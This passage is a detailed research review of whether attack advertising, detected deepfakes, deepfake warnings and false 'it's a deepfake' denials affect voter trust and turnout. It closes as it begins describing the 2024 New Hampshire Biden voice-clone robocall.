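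The distinction is sensible, and it matters for synthetic media because a deceptive fake is much closer to a smear than to fair criticism. The evidence for it is weaker than the sample size suggests, because all three results only just reached statistical significance and tone varied across just 30 races. The finding on ads is also uncertain because Kahn and Kenney multiplied the ads' negativity by the candidates' spending without adjusting for spending separately. Expensive campaigns may raise turnout whatever the ads say, so the apparent benefit of negative ads could partly be an effect of spending.

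Lau and colleagues summarise later studies with conflicting results on whether mudslinging makes people less willing to vote. Using data from the 2000 election, Brader and Corrigan found that it slightly reduced people's intention to vote in the primaries (d = −0.04) but had no clear effect in the general election. But when Brooks and Geer randomly assigned 1,748 people to read ads from an invented candidate for Congress, those who saw uncivil attacks were more likely than those who saw positive ads to say they would vote (d = 0.09), even though people judged the uncivil ads far less fair and informative.

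### Pooling 111 studies

Individual studies had produced conflicting results, so Richard Lau and his colleagues combined them. Their first meta-analysis, published alongside the 1999 exchange, covered 52 studies and found no significant support for demobilisation. The 2007 update covered 111 studies with 294 findings, including 57 tests of the effect on turnout. To reduce the risk of missing unpublished null results, they wrote to about 275 scholars to ask for any relevant work.

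They converted every finding to Cohen's d, weighted it by the number of cases behind it, and adjusted for unreliable measurement. Many studies reported only a t statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. For those, they used an approximation in which df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of cases:

d = 2t / √df

This formula inflates effect sizes from small samples. A t of 2 becomes a d of 0.08 in a survey of 2,500 people but 0.8 in a comparison of 25 states. The original team's 1992 Senate analysis therefore enters the collection with a d of −1.27, although a 4.5-point gap in individuals' chances of voting is a d of only about −0.09. Weighting by the number of cases corrects most of this, because 34 elections then count for very little beside thousands of survey respondents, so the weighted averages are much more informative than the raw ones.

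| Outcome | Number of findings | Average effect (d) after adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to vote | 21 | −0.02 |
| Voting | 36 | +0.03 |
| Political efficacy | 21 | −0.04 |
| Trust in government | 11 | −0.07 |
| Public mood | 10 | −0.04 |

The 57 turnout findings averaged +0.02, which is not distinguishable from zero. Lau and colleagues conclude that the literature provides no general support for the hypothesis that attack advertising lowers turnout.

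Lau and colleagues' "voting" category includes people's own reports after an election as well as official results. The average effect of +0.03 was statistically significant, but they dismiss it as too small to matter in practice. That seems too quick, because where about half the electorate votes, a d of 0.03 is one and a half percentage points of turnout, enough to matter to a campaign. The better reason for caution is that the average rests mostly on surveys, in which people interested in politics both notice attacks and vote.

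Some of the best evidence in the collection comes from an experiment during the 2000 presidential campaign, in which almost 20,000 members of a survey panel watched zero, one or two real ads by George W. Bush or Al Gore. The sample was far larger than in the 1994 experiments, so the estimates are more precise. After the election, reported turnout was, if anything, slightly higher among people who had seen attacks, by d = 0.03 for one negative ad and 0.01 for two. One or two extra ads may have little effect on anyone in the middle of a presidential campaign, but that applies equally to the positive ads in the 1994 study.

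Lau and colleagues also examined why results differed. Studies with invented candidates tended to find demobilisation, while studies with real ones tended to find the opposite, though only before the statistical adjustments. Perhaps people have little reason to care who wins a made-up election, so they have little besides an unpleasant ad to base their response on. Studies that measure turnout intentions after showing people a deepfake of a fictional politician are likely to have the same problem.

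The effects on trust and efficacy were small but much more consistent than those on turnout, and they were larger when people saw more negative ads. Attack advertising therefore seems to make people somewhat more cynical. But if cynicism regularly kept people at home, the average effect on turnout should also be negative. Either the cynicism is too slight to affect many people's behaviour, or something else about attacks, such as the sense that the election matters, offsets it.

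Weak evidence suggests that attacks discourage independents from voting while encouraging partisans. Only nine studies tested this, and the result was not significant at the usual level even on a one-sided test. It agrees with Kahn and Kenney's finding on mudslinging, but not with the 1992 survey, in which independents who remembered negative ads were more likely to vote.

Attacks also did not clearly help the attacker. On average, they lowered opinions of the target by d = 0.14 and opinions of the attacker by d = 0.21, and they had no reliable effect on vote choice.

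### Exposing a misleading ad

The *ad watch*, a news report that checks a campaign commercial, is the closest thing in this research to a warning about a fake. Ansolabehere and Iyengar ran three experiments with real ad watches that CNN had broadcast in 1992. Each report replayed the ad, stamped "MISLEADING" or "FALSE" in red capitals over the claims it disputed, and gave contrary information. A comparison group saw the same newscast with a human-interest story in place of the ad watch.

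The reports widened the criticised candidates' lead over their opponents. Ansolabehere and Iyengar suspect that replaying the ad made its message easier to remember, or that viewers thought the journalists were being unfair. Iyengar and Simon note that other researchers found that ad watches worked as intended, so this boost may not be typical.

Republican and Democratic viewers were no less willing to vote after seeing an ad watch. Among independents, 29% of those who saw the ad watch expressed high confidence in government, compared with 38% in the comparison group. Learning that a campaign had lied may have made some independents more cynical, but the evidence on attack ads gives little reason to assume that it also made them less likely to vote.

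### Voters who have already chosen

Political scientist Yanna Krupnikov has proposed that the findings conflict because researchers ignored timing. In *When Does Negativity Demobilize?* (2011), she draws on the psychology of decision-making to separate two choices a voter makes, first whom to support and then whether to act on that preference. An attack seen before the first choice helps the voter tell the candidates apart, but an attack on the chosen candidate after that point makes the choice look worse. The voter may not want to support someone they have already rejected, so staying home becomes easier.

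On this account, an attack demobilises only voters who have already chosen a candidate, and only when it targets that candidate. Krupnikov supported the argument with two independent tests. Her follow-up, *How Negativity Can Increase and Decrease Voter Turnout*, combined observational data with experiments and found that negativity mobilised people at one stage and demobilised them at others.

Her condition resembles the first of the three routes in *Going Negative*, in which the target's supporters drop out, but it also specifies when this happens. It would also explain an average effect close to zero. Suppose 1,000 people see an attack, of whom 400 support the target, 400 support the attacker and 200 are undecided. If turnout falls by three percentage points among the target's supporters and rises by five among the undecided, 12 fewer supporters and ten more undecided people vote. Total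 turnout falls by two people in 1,000, which no survey would detect, but the target loses 12 votes and may fall further behind if the new voters favour the attacker.

The theory is hard to test because researchers can randomly assign when an ad runs but not when a person makes up their mind. People who are still undecided in late October usually care less about politics than people who decided in June, so they may react differently to an attack for reasons unrelated to timing. In real campaigns, voters also see attacks on both candidates for months, which makes it difficult to tell which attack came at the critical moment.

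Nearly all of this evidence is American. In a two-party contest, a voter who stops liking their candidate can do little except abstain or switch sides. A Dutch or German voter could move to a similar party, so attacks that lower turnout in the United States might only change how people vote in those countries. This is a guess based on the theory, and it needs testing in countries with several competitive parties.

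Strong party loyalty may also matter, because many Americans now dislike the other party so much that an attack from it could make them more determined to vote. *Who Turns Out When Campaigns Turn Negative?*, a study presented at a conference in April 2026, used a survey experiment on the 2025 race for governor of Virginia to examine whether attacks from the opposing party make partisans more likely to vote and independents less likely. If so, a late attack could bring out the target's committed supporters, whereas Krupnikov's theory predicts that they would stay at home.

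## What do field studies using official turnout records show?

Official voting records avoid errors in self-reported voting and include people who stop answering surveys. For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (March 2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues enrolled 36,906 Facebook users before the 2020 US election, but only 27,608 completed the final survey. If political ads put some people off politics, those people may also have skipped the survey, so researchers who relied on it could miss a drop in turnout.

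To link ads to votes, researchers can randomly select people from the voter file, arrange for a campaign not to show them its ads, and check after the election whether they and the remaining voters turned out. They can also recruit users of a platform and match their details to state records. Some matches will be wrong because people move or share a name, but these errors occur equally in every group, so they tend to shrink a real effect rather than create a false one. When researchers can't randomise the ads, they compare official turnout in places that saw different numbers of them.

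### How many voters a study needs

Field studies need enormous samples because even a small change in turnout matters. Half a percentage point is 20,000 people in a state with four million registered voters. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here p is the turnout rate and δ is the change the researchers want to detect, both written as fractions. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a half-point change from 50% turnout:

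n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.85 / 0.005² ≈ 157,000

Halving the effect quadruples the number, so a quarter-point change takes about 628,000 people in each group.

The calculation assumes that everyone in the treated group sees the ads. If only 60% do, a half-point effect on those people becomes 0.3 points across the whole group, and the researchers need about 436,000 people in each group. If past voting explains 30% of the variation in turnout, accounting for it reduces the required number by 30%.

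### Eight months of ads against Trump

Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, report one of the few experiments this large. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit organisation, spent $8.9 million on online ads meant to reduce support for Donald Trump and increase support for Joe Biden. The ads ran for eight months in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and targeted registered voters whom a statistical model placed near the middle on support for Trump. The researchers compared turnout among 1,711,547 people Acronym targeted with turnout among 287,735 people they had randomly assigned to a control group, which Acronym left out of its campaign.

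Turnout was 54.6% in both groups. After adjusting for past voting and other differences, the researchers estimated that the ads changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17.

Facebook matched only about 60% of the targeted people to accounts, and those people saw an average of 754 of the ads. If the ads affected nobody else, dividing the estimated effect by 0.6 gives an effect of −0.1 points on the people Acronym reached, with a range from −0.5 to about 0.3. The true figures could be somewhat larger because some of the matches were probably wrong.

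The average combined two estimates with opposite signs. The ads raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden (Trump support scores of 30 to 40 out of 100) and lowered it by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump (scores of 60 to 70). The 0.7-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but its confidence interval ran from almost zero to 1.4 points.

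Aggarwal and colleagues describe these as small mobilising and demobilising effects, but the evidence for demobilisation is weaker than this description suggests. The estimated 0.3-point drop in turnout among Trump leaners had a standard error of 0.3 points, so chance would produce a change that large roughly a third of the time. The evidence that the ads affected the two groups differently is stronger than the evidence that they stopped anyone from voting.

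The researchers had planned to compare people by party registration, but it was missing for 72% of them, so they used Trump support scores instead. They made the switch after seeing data on early voting but before seeing the final turnout data. The two groups later turned out to differ most in early voting, by 1.0 point in Biden's favour, while in-person voting differed by 0.3 points in Trump's favour. The switch was reasonable, but its timing makes a p-value of 0.036 less convincing.

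Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced the original estimates from the same data. They then used a causal forest, a machine-learning method for estimating how effects vary between people, and found larger effects and a statistically significant average. They attribute the discrepancy to the method and do not think it undermines the original findings. Even with two million people, the choice of method can affect whether an effect this small is statistically distinguishable from zero. The original comparison seems the safer guide to the average effect because it depends on fewer modelling choices.

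The experiment left out some of the people who matter most to the demobilisation hypothesis. Acronym's ads attacked Trump, but it did not target his firmest supporters. The analysis also excluded everyone over 55 because Acronym had lost some of its records of whom it targeted. Many of the ads were ordinary news stories that Acronym paid to promote, which are milder than a typical attack ad.

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude from the small effects they found that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide the 2016 election. That is a fair inference about paid ads, but spending is a poor guide to the reach of a video that people share for free.

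### Taking the ads away

People in Acronym's control group still saw other organisations' political ads. Allcott and colleagues removed all political ads from some users' feeds for the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign, in separate experiments with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users who kept their usual feeds saw an average of 23 political ads a week, though half saw about nine or fewer.

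The researchers found no detectable effect on turnout on either platform. Among Facebook users, the estimated effect of seeing the ads on turnout, based on official records, was −0.9 points (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 1.3). The estimate was −1.6 points for Democrats (−4.4 to 1.2) and 0.2 points for Republicans (−3.3 to 3.8).

The results for self-reported turnout were more precise, and Allcott and colleagues rule out effects greater than 0.69 percentage points. Their paper prints that figure as "0.0069 percentage points", but the numbers must be fractions, because otherwise its estimate that $1,000 of ads brought out at most 8.7 extra voters would not make sense.

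Allcott and colleagues interpret their findings as evidence against the claim that political ads demobilise voters. The self-reported results support this interpretation, but the official records are less conclusive. The records make a five-point fall in turnout, like the gap between negative and positive ads in the 1994 laboratory experiments, look unlikely, but they do not rule out a fall of two or three points, which would be very large for a real election. The researchers had chosen their sample sizes to detect changes in reported turnout of 1.5 points on Facebook and 1.4 on Instagram.

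The mix of ads also limits the test. Democrats mostly saw ads for Democrats, Republicans mostly saw ads for Republicans, and 46% of the presidential ads on Facebook asked for donations. Few people would have seen sustained attacks on their own candidate, which is when Krupnikov expects demobilisation.

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* reports a companion experiment in which some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election. The effects on turnout were again close to zero. Deactivation removed friends' posts and unpaid political videos as well as ads, so this result also bears on material that no campaign paid to promote. But users also missed the platforms' reminders to vote. If the reminders raised turnout and hostile material lowered it, the two effects could have cancelled out.

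### Either side of a television border

Researchers can rarely randomise television ads during a presidential campaign, but American broadcasting rules provide a partial substitute. Nearly every county belongs to a single media market, and local cable companies have to carry that market's stations. Campaigns buy ads for whole markets, so neighbouring counties in different markets can get very different numbers of ads for reasons unrelated to their own voters.

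Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, illustrate this with Fayette and Shelby, two rural Illinois counties with about 22,000 people each and similar incomes. Fayette belongs to the St. Louis market, which extends into Missouri, a battleground state in 2008. Stations in the St. Louis market broadcast thousands of presidential ads in the last 60 days of that year's campaign, while those in Shelby's market broadcast fewer than 20.

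The researchers compared pairs like this one, within the same state, for the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. In the raw data, turnout was 0.21 points higher for every ten additional ads that the average adult saw. This difference almost disappeared when they compared only neighbouring counties. Campaigns had apparently advertised where turnout would have been high anyway.

In the preferred analysis, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of ten additional ads on turnout ran from −0.004 to 0.036 points. Adults in the average county saw 71 ads. If every ad had the same effect, all the presidential ads together changed turnout by between −0.03 and 0.26 points. This limits the possible effect much more tightly than the Facebook experiment does.

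Some households near a border watch stations from the wrong side, which would make the estimated effect too small. Spenkuch and Toniatti show how to correct for this if a fraction q of households do so:

true effect = estimated effect / (1 − 2q)

If 5% of households watch the wrong stations, the true effect is about 1.1 times the estimate. Even if 20% do, it is only 1.67 times the estimate, which would raise the upper limit from 0.26 to about 0.43 points.

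No such correction can fix the fact that neighbouring counties share a national political culture. If years of attack ads had made Americans everywhere more disgusted with politics, turnout might have fallen equally in Fayette and Shelby, and the comparison would show no difference. Experiments that withhold ads from some people for a few months have the same limitation.

Jonathan Krasno and Donald Green reached a similar conclusion in 2008 with a less precise method. They compared 128 media markets, relying on the fact that some voters see many presidential ads only because their market overlaps a battleground state. Spenkuch and Toniatti report that Krasno and Green estimated that ten more ads per viewer raised turnout by 0.05 points, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16.

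Campaigns do raise turnout in other ways. Enos and Fowler (2015), who also compared voters across geographic boundaries, conclude that campaign efforts as a whole bring out millions of additional voters. In a review of research on negative campaigning, the Polarization Research Lab notes that canvassing has increased turnout in hundreds of field experiments. Researchers can therefore detect large enough effects in official records, which makes the near-zero results for ads more credible.

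### The same total, different voters

Advertising can change who votes without changing how many people vote. Suppose Acronym's estimates are exactly right and apply to 100,000 Biden leaners and 100,000 Trump leaners. The ads would bring out 400 more Biden leaners and keep 300 Trump leaners at home. Turnout among the 200,000 would rise by 100 people, or 0.05 points, too small a change for even Acronym's experiment to detect.

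If everyone voted as they leaned, the gap between the candidates would move by 700 votes. The real shift would probably be smaller because some leaners may vote for the other candidate. If a score of 35 means a 35% chance of preferring Trump, the 400 additional voters would cast 260 votes for Biden and 140 for Trump, a net gain of 120 for Biden. By the same reasoning, the absence of the 300 Trump leaners would take a net 90 votes from Trump, for a total shift of 210 votes.

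It would be larger if the ads mostly discouraged people who really would have voted for Trump. The researchers could not check this because the ballot is secret. They also could not tell whether Trump leaners thought worse of him or had only become less enthusiastic.

Spenkuch and Toniatti looked for the same pattern using voter files that included home addresses. They studied registered Democrats and Republicans living within 25 kilometres of a media market border. Adults on one side saw about 20 more ads favouring the Democratic candidate than adults on the other. On the side with fewer of these ads, registered Democrats were five to six percentage points less likely to vote than registered Republicans. The gap was almost two points smaller across the border. Most of their estimates imply that ten additional ads favouring a party raise its supporters' turnout by 0.4 to 1.2 points relative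 to the other party's supporters.

Democrats appeared more likely to vote where their candidate had the advantage in ads. Republicans there tended to be less likely to vote, but that result varied more across analyses.

These effects are hard to reconcile with Acronym's. Ten television ads shifted relative turnout by about 0.8 points, while Acronym's 754 online ads shifted it by 0.7. Even after allowing for the targeted people whom Facebook could not match, the television ads had roughly 50 times as much effect per ad. Some difference is expected, because only about half of Acronym's videos played for even two seconds, and registered partisans may respond more strongly than people in the middle. But a factor of 50 still seems too large, and the television estimate may be too high.

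According to an abstract on the Election Law Blog, a later study by Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw used border comparisons for elections from 2000 to 2018, along with surveys and registration data, and concluded that television ads work mainly by persuading voters rather than by mobilising partisans. The study covered many offices besides the presidency, so its results may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, the two sets of results leave it uncertain how much television advertising changes who votes.

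### Separating attacks from other ads

Most of these studies test whether advertising in general affects turnout, rather than whether attacks do. To isolate the effect of negativity, researchers have to compare attacks with other messages.

| Study | What differed between the groups | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | A campaign mainly against Trump, or no such campaign | A largely negative campaign, with no positive one for comparison |
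| Allcott and colleagues | All political ads, or none | Advertising in general |
| Krasno and Green | Number of television ads | Advertising in general |
| Spenkuch and Toniatti, counties | Number of television ads | Advertising in general, with a less precise test by tone |
| Spenkuch and Toniatti, individual voters | Balance of Democratic and Republican ads | Partisan advertising, with too little precision to isolate attacks |

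In their comparison of counties, Spenkuch and Toniatti found that positive and negative ads, analyzed separately, each had close to zero effect on total turnout. They suspect that attack ads are the reason a candidate's advertising might keep the opponent's supporters at home, but they call this speculative.

Researchers can isolate the effect of negativity better with mail and phone calls. A campaign can send an attack to one household, a positive message to another and nothing to a third, and researchers can then check all three households' turnout in the voter file. Even this design may not isolate the effect of tone. *Negative Campaigning, Fundraising, and Voter Turnout*, which describes a field experiment, points out that negative messages may work because they contain more information. A clean test would present the same facts in both tones.

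The few experiments with negative messages do not show a consistent fall in turnout. In a 2006 study of a mayoral race, David Niven found that people who received negative mail were more likely to vote than people who received none. In two field experiments published in 2010, Kevin Arceneaux and David Nickerson found no reliable difference between the effects of negative and positive messages.

Experiments in local races usually have small samples. With 2,000 people in each group and turnout around 30%, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about four percentage points but will miss most smaller ones. When such a study finds a significant effect, chance has often made the estimate too large.

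Using data from the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections, Gordon, Lovett and colleagues (2023) found in *Disentangling the Effects of Ad Tone on Voter Turnout and Candidate Choice* that positive ads raised turnout, while negative ads were better at shifting votes between candidates. The ads were not randomised, so the result depends on how well the statistical model accounts for campaigns' choices. If the result is right, positive ads may account for part of the gap in the 1994 laboratory experiments.

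## Do detected fakes make people distrust real footage and politics?

A detected fake could also keep people from voting without deceiving them, by teaching them that any footage may be false. Suppose a voter assumes that one striking political clip in a hundred is fake, then catches several fakes in a month and raises her estimate to one in five. The next genuine recording of a candidate taking a bribe will persuade her less than it would have before. If fakes have become that common, she is right to be more careful. She is worse off only if she doubts real footage more than the facts justify, or stops trying to tell real from fake. Turnout would fall only if those doubts also made voting seem pointless.

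Researchers have good evidence that fakes, warnings and false accusations make people doubt footage, but almost no evidence that this doubt stops people from voting.

### Uncertainty after a deepfake

In 2018 BuzzFeed released a video in which Barack Obama seems to call Donald Trump a crude name, until a split screen shows the comedian Jordan Peele supplying the voice. Researchers in Britain used the video in an experiment with 2,005 people. Some saw a 4- or 26-second clip that ended with the insult, and others saw the full video with the reveal. When asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name, 16% of all participants were deceived and said yes, while 33% were unsure and said they did not know.

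Among people who saw a version without the reveal, 35% to 37% said they did not know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. The share who said yes was similar across the groups, at 15% to 17%. The word "ever" in the question probably increased uncertainty in every group, since nobody can be sure what Obama says in private.

People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale, after an adjustment for how much they had trusted it beforehand. The researchers multiplied this by the extra uncertainty that the deceptive cuts produced (8.5 percentage points) to estimate how much the cuts reduced trust by making people unsure:

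0.085 × (−0.175) ≈ −0.015

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers randomly assigned which videos people saw, but not whether they felt uncertain. People who answer "don't know" may differ from others in ways that also affect their trust. Comparing the randomised groups directly avoids that problem and shows a difference in trust of only about 0.01 points, which chance could easily produce.

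The full video is the closest thing in this experiment to a detected fake, and it left people less uncertain than the undetected versions did. But every participant saw a version of the video, so the experiment can't show whether seeing a detected fake makes people warier than seeing no fake.

In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024) gave 951 German participants a genuine or deepfaked item as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, and measured their views before and after revealing whether it was real. People who learned that their item was fake then found audio-visual media less credible in general, whichever format they had received, while those given a genuine item did not. Confidence in telling real from fake fell in both groups, perhaps because the reveal reminded everyone how good fakes can be.

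The British and German results are compatible because revealing a fake can settle what people think of that video while lowering their opinion of video in general. How the fake is revealed may also matter. Peele revealed his own trick about 35 seconds into a joke, whereas the German participants learned that researchers had fooled them after judging the item.

Viewers might become warier even if they aren't told that a video is fake. In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), half of 100 participants watched realistic AI-generated videos and the other half watched human-made ones, then everyone watched human-made videos. The study reports that the AI videos disrupted confidence in the authentic ones. But with about 50 people in each group, it could reliably detect only effects larger than about d = 0.55, so it needs repeating with more participants and with political footage.

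### General warnings about deepfakes

News stories often warn that deepfakes exist without identifying one. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) tested such a warning in two experiments. In one, 1,396 Americans watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the original recording and half saw a face-swapped deepfake of it. In the other, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched real footage from 2002 of him promising to protect a woman's right to choose.

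Half the participants in each experiment saw a notice above the clip. It said that deepfakes increasingly worried computer scientists and could make people appear to say things they had never said.

| Video | Notice | Disagreed that it was a deepfake | Neither | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the invented politician | No | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| Deepfake of the invented politician | Yes | 25.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
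| Genuine Romney clip | No | 29.9% | 45.9% | 24.2% |
| Genuine Romney clip | Yes | 24.8% | 40.6% | 34.6% |

The notice therefore led about one viewer in ten to believe that a real video of a well-known politician was fake. It also did not help people spot the deepfake. On a seven-point scale, it raised suspicion of the essential-oils deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real recording by 0.73.

The notice also made viewers of the Romney clip less likely to believe a true fact about him. The share who agreed that he had ever supported women's access to abortion fell by 14.1 percentage points. When participants had to name three facts about him in their own words, the share who described him as pro-choice fell by 3.1 points.

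It is less clear that general knowledge about deepfakes has the same effect. A viewer who sees a deepfake warning directly above a clip may reasonably take it as a hint that the clip is fake. The generic warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's bribe experiment, which made a genuine confession less damning, could have been taken this way. Someone who read an article warning about deepfakes last week has no such hint about a particular clip. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that the delay between warning and clip is usually longer outside an experiment, but point out that people may also hear the warning far more often.

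Teaching people what to look for may help them spot fakes without making them distrust real footage. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Feuerriegel, 2025), 1,200 Americans received one of several short lessons, such as a list of common flaws or practice with feedback. The lessons improved their ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points and did not reduce their trust in the real ones. However, the experiment tested still images, not video, and visible flaws become less reliable clues as the technology improves.

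### False accusations against a genuine video

Anyone who wants to discredit a recording can call it fake. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch participants a genuine video of Frans Timmermans promoting the Green Deal, the European Union's climate programme. Some then read a bogus fact-check. One version said the video contained inaccurate claims, and another said the climate lobby had used AI to make Timmermans say things he never said.

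Both accusations made the video less credible, and the effect was still there three days later. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, but it reduced the video's credibility about as much. Suggesting that a video might be fake may therefore be enough to undermine it, even if people aren't convinced.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Two groups that had seen the same material by that point also differed significantly in how credible they found the video, so chance may explain some of the gap between the accused and control groups.

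The accusations did not detectably change support for the Green Deal. That makes sense, because the case for a climate policy hardly depends on whether a commissioner gave a particular speech. But the Romney recording was itself the evidence for what viewers came to believe about him. Doubt about footage should therefore matter most when the footage is the main evidence for a claim, as it often is in a scandal.

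### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested for this benefit in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants watched a video or read a transcript of offensive remarks that one of four former politicians had really made. They then read an invented response in which the politician either said that nobody can know what is true amid so much misinformation or blamed opponents for spreading falsehoods.

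Among people who read a transcript, both responses raised support for the politician compared with silence, by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

Politicians mostly gained nothing by dismissing a video as a deepfake. Only one of four tests found a benefit, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. The same test had found no benefit in early 2021. One possible explanation is that Americans had become more familiar with deepfakes, since the share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%. Another is that party feeling was stronger so soon after an election. Schiff and colleagues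 cannot tell which explanation is right. The comparison with text is also slightly uneven, because the politician had to claim that the video was a deepfake but only that the written story was false.

The liar's dividend may have little to do with AI. In a separate experiment that also used transcripts, blaming misinformation won politicians more support than apologising (0.10 standard deviations), but its advantage over a plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance. Politicians could make plain denials long before deepfakes existed. A fact-check that rejected the politician's claim also removed the benefit, which was already small.

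The video results may be out of date, since all five experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available. In early 2024, Grohmann and colleagues showed 182 people in Germany genuine clips of two American state legislators slurring their words, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either a false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think the video was fake.

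Much of this apparently large dividend could come from the damage an apology does, since apologizing confirms the accusation. The researchers attribute only about a sixth of the gap to people thinking that the video was fake. Comparing the lie with silence would show whether lying itself helps a politician. The participants, most of them students, also knew nothing about the politicians and could not vote for them.

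A false claim that a recording is fake can be useful even if it persuades nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a legal analysis of cases before the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the audio. The claim can have procedural value whether or not the judges accept it. Similarly, a candidate who calls a real recording fake could benefit if journalists can't authenticate it until after the election.

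A 2026 Poynter commentary describes politicians and police dismissing real footage in a familiar pattern of "deny, invoke AI, move on". This pattern is hard to separate from ordinary denial. In one of the commentary's examples, Trump mixed up Greenland and Iceland on camera and his press secretary told a reporter, "No he didn't", a denial that would have been possible before AI-generated video existed.

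If video is so convincing that politicians gain little by falsely calling real footage fake, honest politicians targeted by actual deepfakes may also struggle to rebut them, as Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) note in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*.

None of these experiments tested whether people who have recently detected a fake are easier to persuade that a genuine video is fake, so they do not show that detected fakes cause the liar's dividend. Researchers could test this by first showing some participants a deepfake and revealing that it is fake, then presenting all participants with the same genuine scandal and the same false denial.

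### From distrust to staying at home

Distrust of footage differs from distrust of politics. In four experiments, Schiff and colleagues found no sign that trust in the media was lower after false claims of misinformation than after silence. It was lower than after an apology, but an apology may raise trust by confirming that the journalists were right.

People who distrust the media seem to think they see more fakes, but that does not show which causes the other. *The Role of Self-Efficacy and Intellectual Humility* (2025) examines how *perceived* exposure to deepfakes relates to media cynicism. A cynical person may report more exposure because they label more genuine clips as fake. Grohmann and colleagues found a similar correlation (−0.20) between thinking the slurred speech was fake and trusting the media. Trust was also about 0.1 points lower on a five-point scale among participants who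 had read the deepfake claim, but chance could easily produce that difference with 182 people.

People may also be selective about what they doubt. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on deepfakes about the war in Sudan and found that only 10.3% mentioned AI. People mostly rejected the posts because the story clashed with their politics, and some accepted the footage but disputed what it meant. These findings may not apply to elections, since the study looked at a war and commenters are not typical viewers. But if voters behave similarly, a Republican in Texas will doubt clips that embarrass Paxton and a Democrat will doubt clips that embarrass Talarico. Both would then know less about the candidates, but this would not reduce their reasons to vote.

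None of the experiments in this section measured turnout, so the link from distrust to abstention rests on other evidence. Research on attack advertising suggests that a little more cynicism does not usually stop people from voting. The effect probably depends on what people distrust. A voter who thinks officials will falsify the count has a much better reason to abstain than one who distrusts political news on social media but can still rely on newspapers, friends or the party label.

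Distrust can also raise turnout. Voters who believe that the government lies may vote to remove it, and those who believe that the other party is forging videos may vote to punish it. Politicians already appeal to this distrust. In Schiff and colleagues' experiments, politicians who blamed their opponents for a written story gained 0.28 standard deviations of support among their own party's voters. The measure of support included willingness to vote for the politician, but the experiments did not test whether people who would otherwise have stayed at home would vote.

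A rough calculation suggests how small the effect of a single video would be. Take the British estimate at face value, so that a deceptive deepfake lowers trust by 0.015 points through uncertainty. Assume, generously, that each point of trust on the four-point scale raises turnout by five percentage points:

0.015 × 5 = 0.075 percentage points

That is less than one voter in a thousand. Researchers would need about seven million people in each group to reliably detect an effect that small where turnout is 50%.

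The larger unknown is the effect of repeated exposure. Seeing fifty fakes might do much more damage than seeing one, or people might get used to them. The 2020 experiment in which people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks found almost no change in turnout, but political deepfakes were uncommon then, so those people would have seen few of them anyway.

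## Have synthetic media kept people from voting in real elections?

If distrust of footage lowers turnout, it does so indirectly. A fake can also discourage voting directly, by telling people not to vote or persuading them that their vote won't count. "King James" attacked Talarico but did neither of these things, so it could have changed turnout only by changing how viewers felt about him, Paxton or the campaign.

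Detection should help more against fakes meant to keep people from voting than against fakes that attack politicians. A viewer who recognises an attack on a politician as fake may still like the politician less, but someone who plans to stay at home because a video said the election was cancelled has no reason to do so after learning that the video is fake. No experiment seems to have tested this prediction, and detection can protect turnout only if people learn about the fake before the polls close.

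### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democratic voters began receiving phone calls in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The voice complained that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats into the Republican primary and called this "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's. It told them, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election", and claimed that voting on Tuesday "only enables the Republicans in their quest to elect Donald Trump again".

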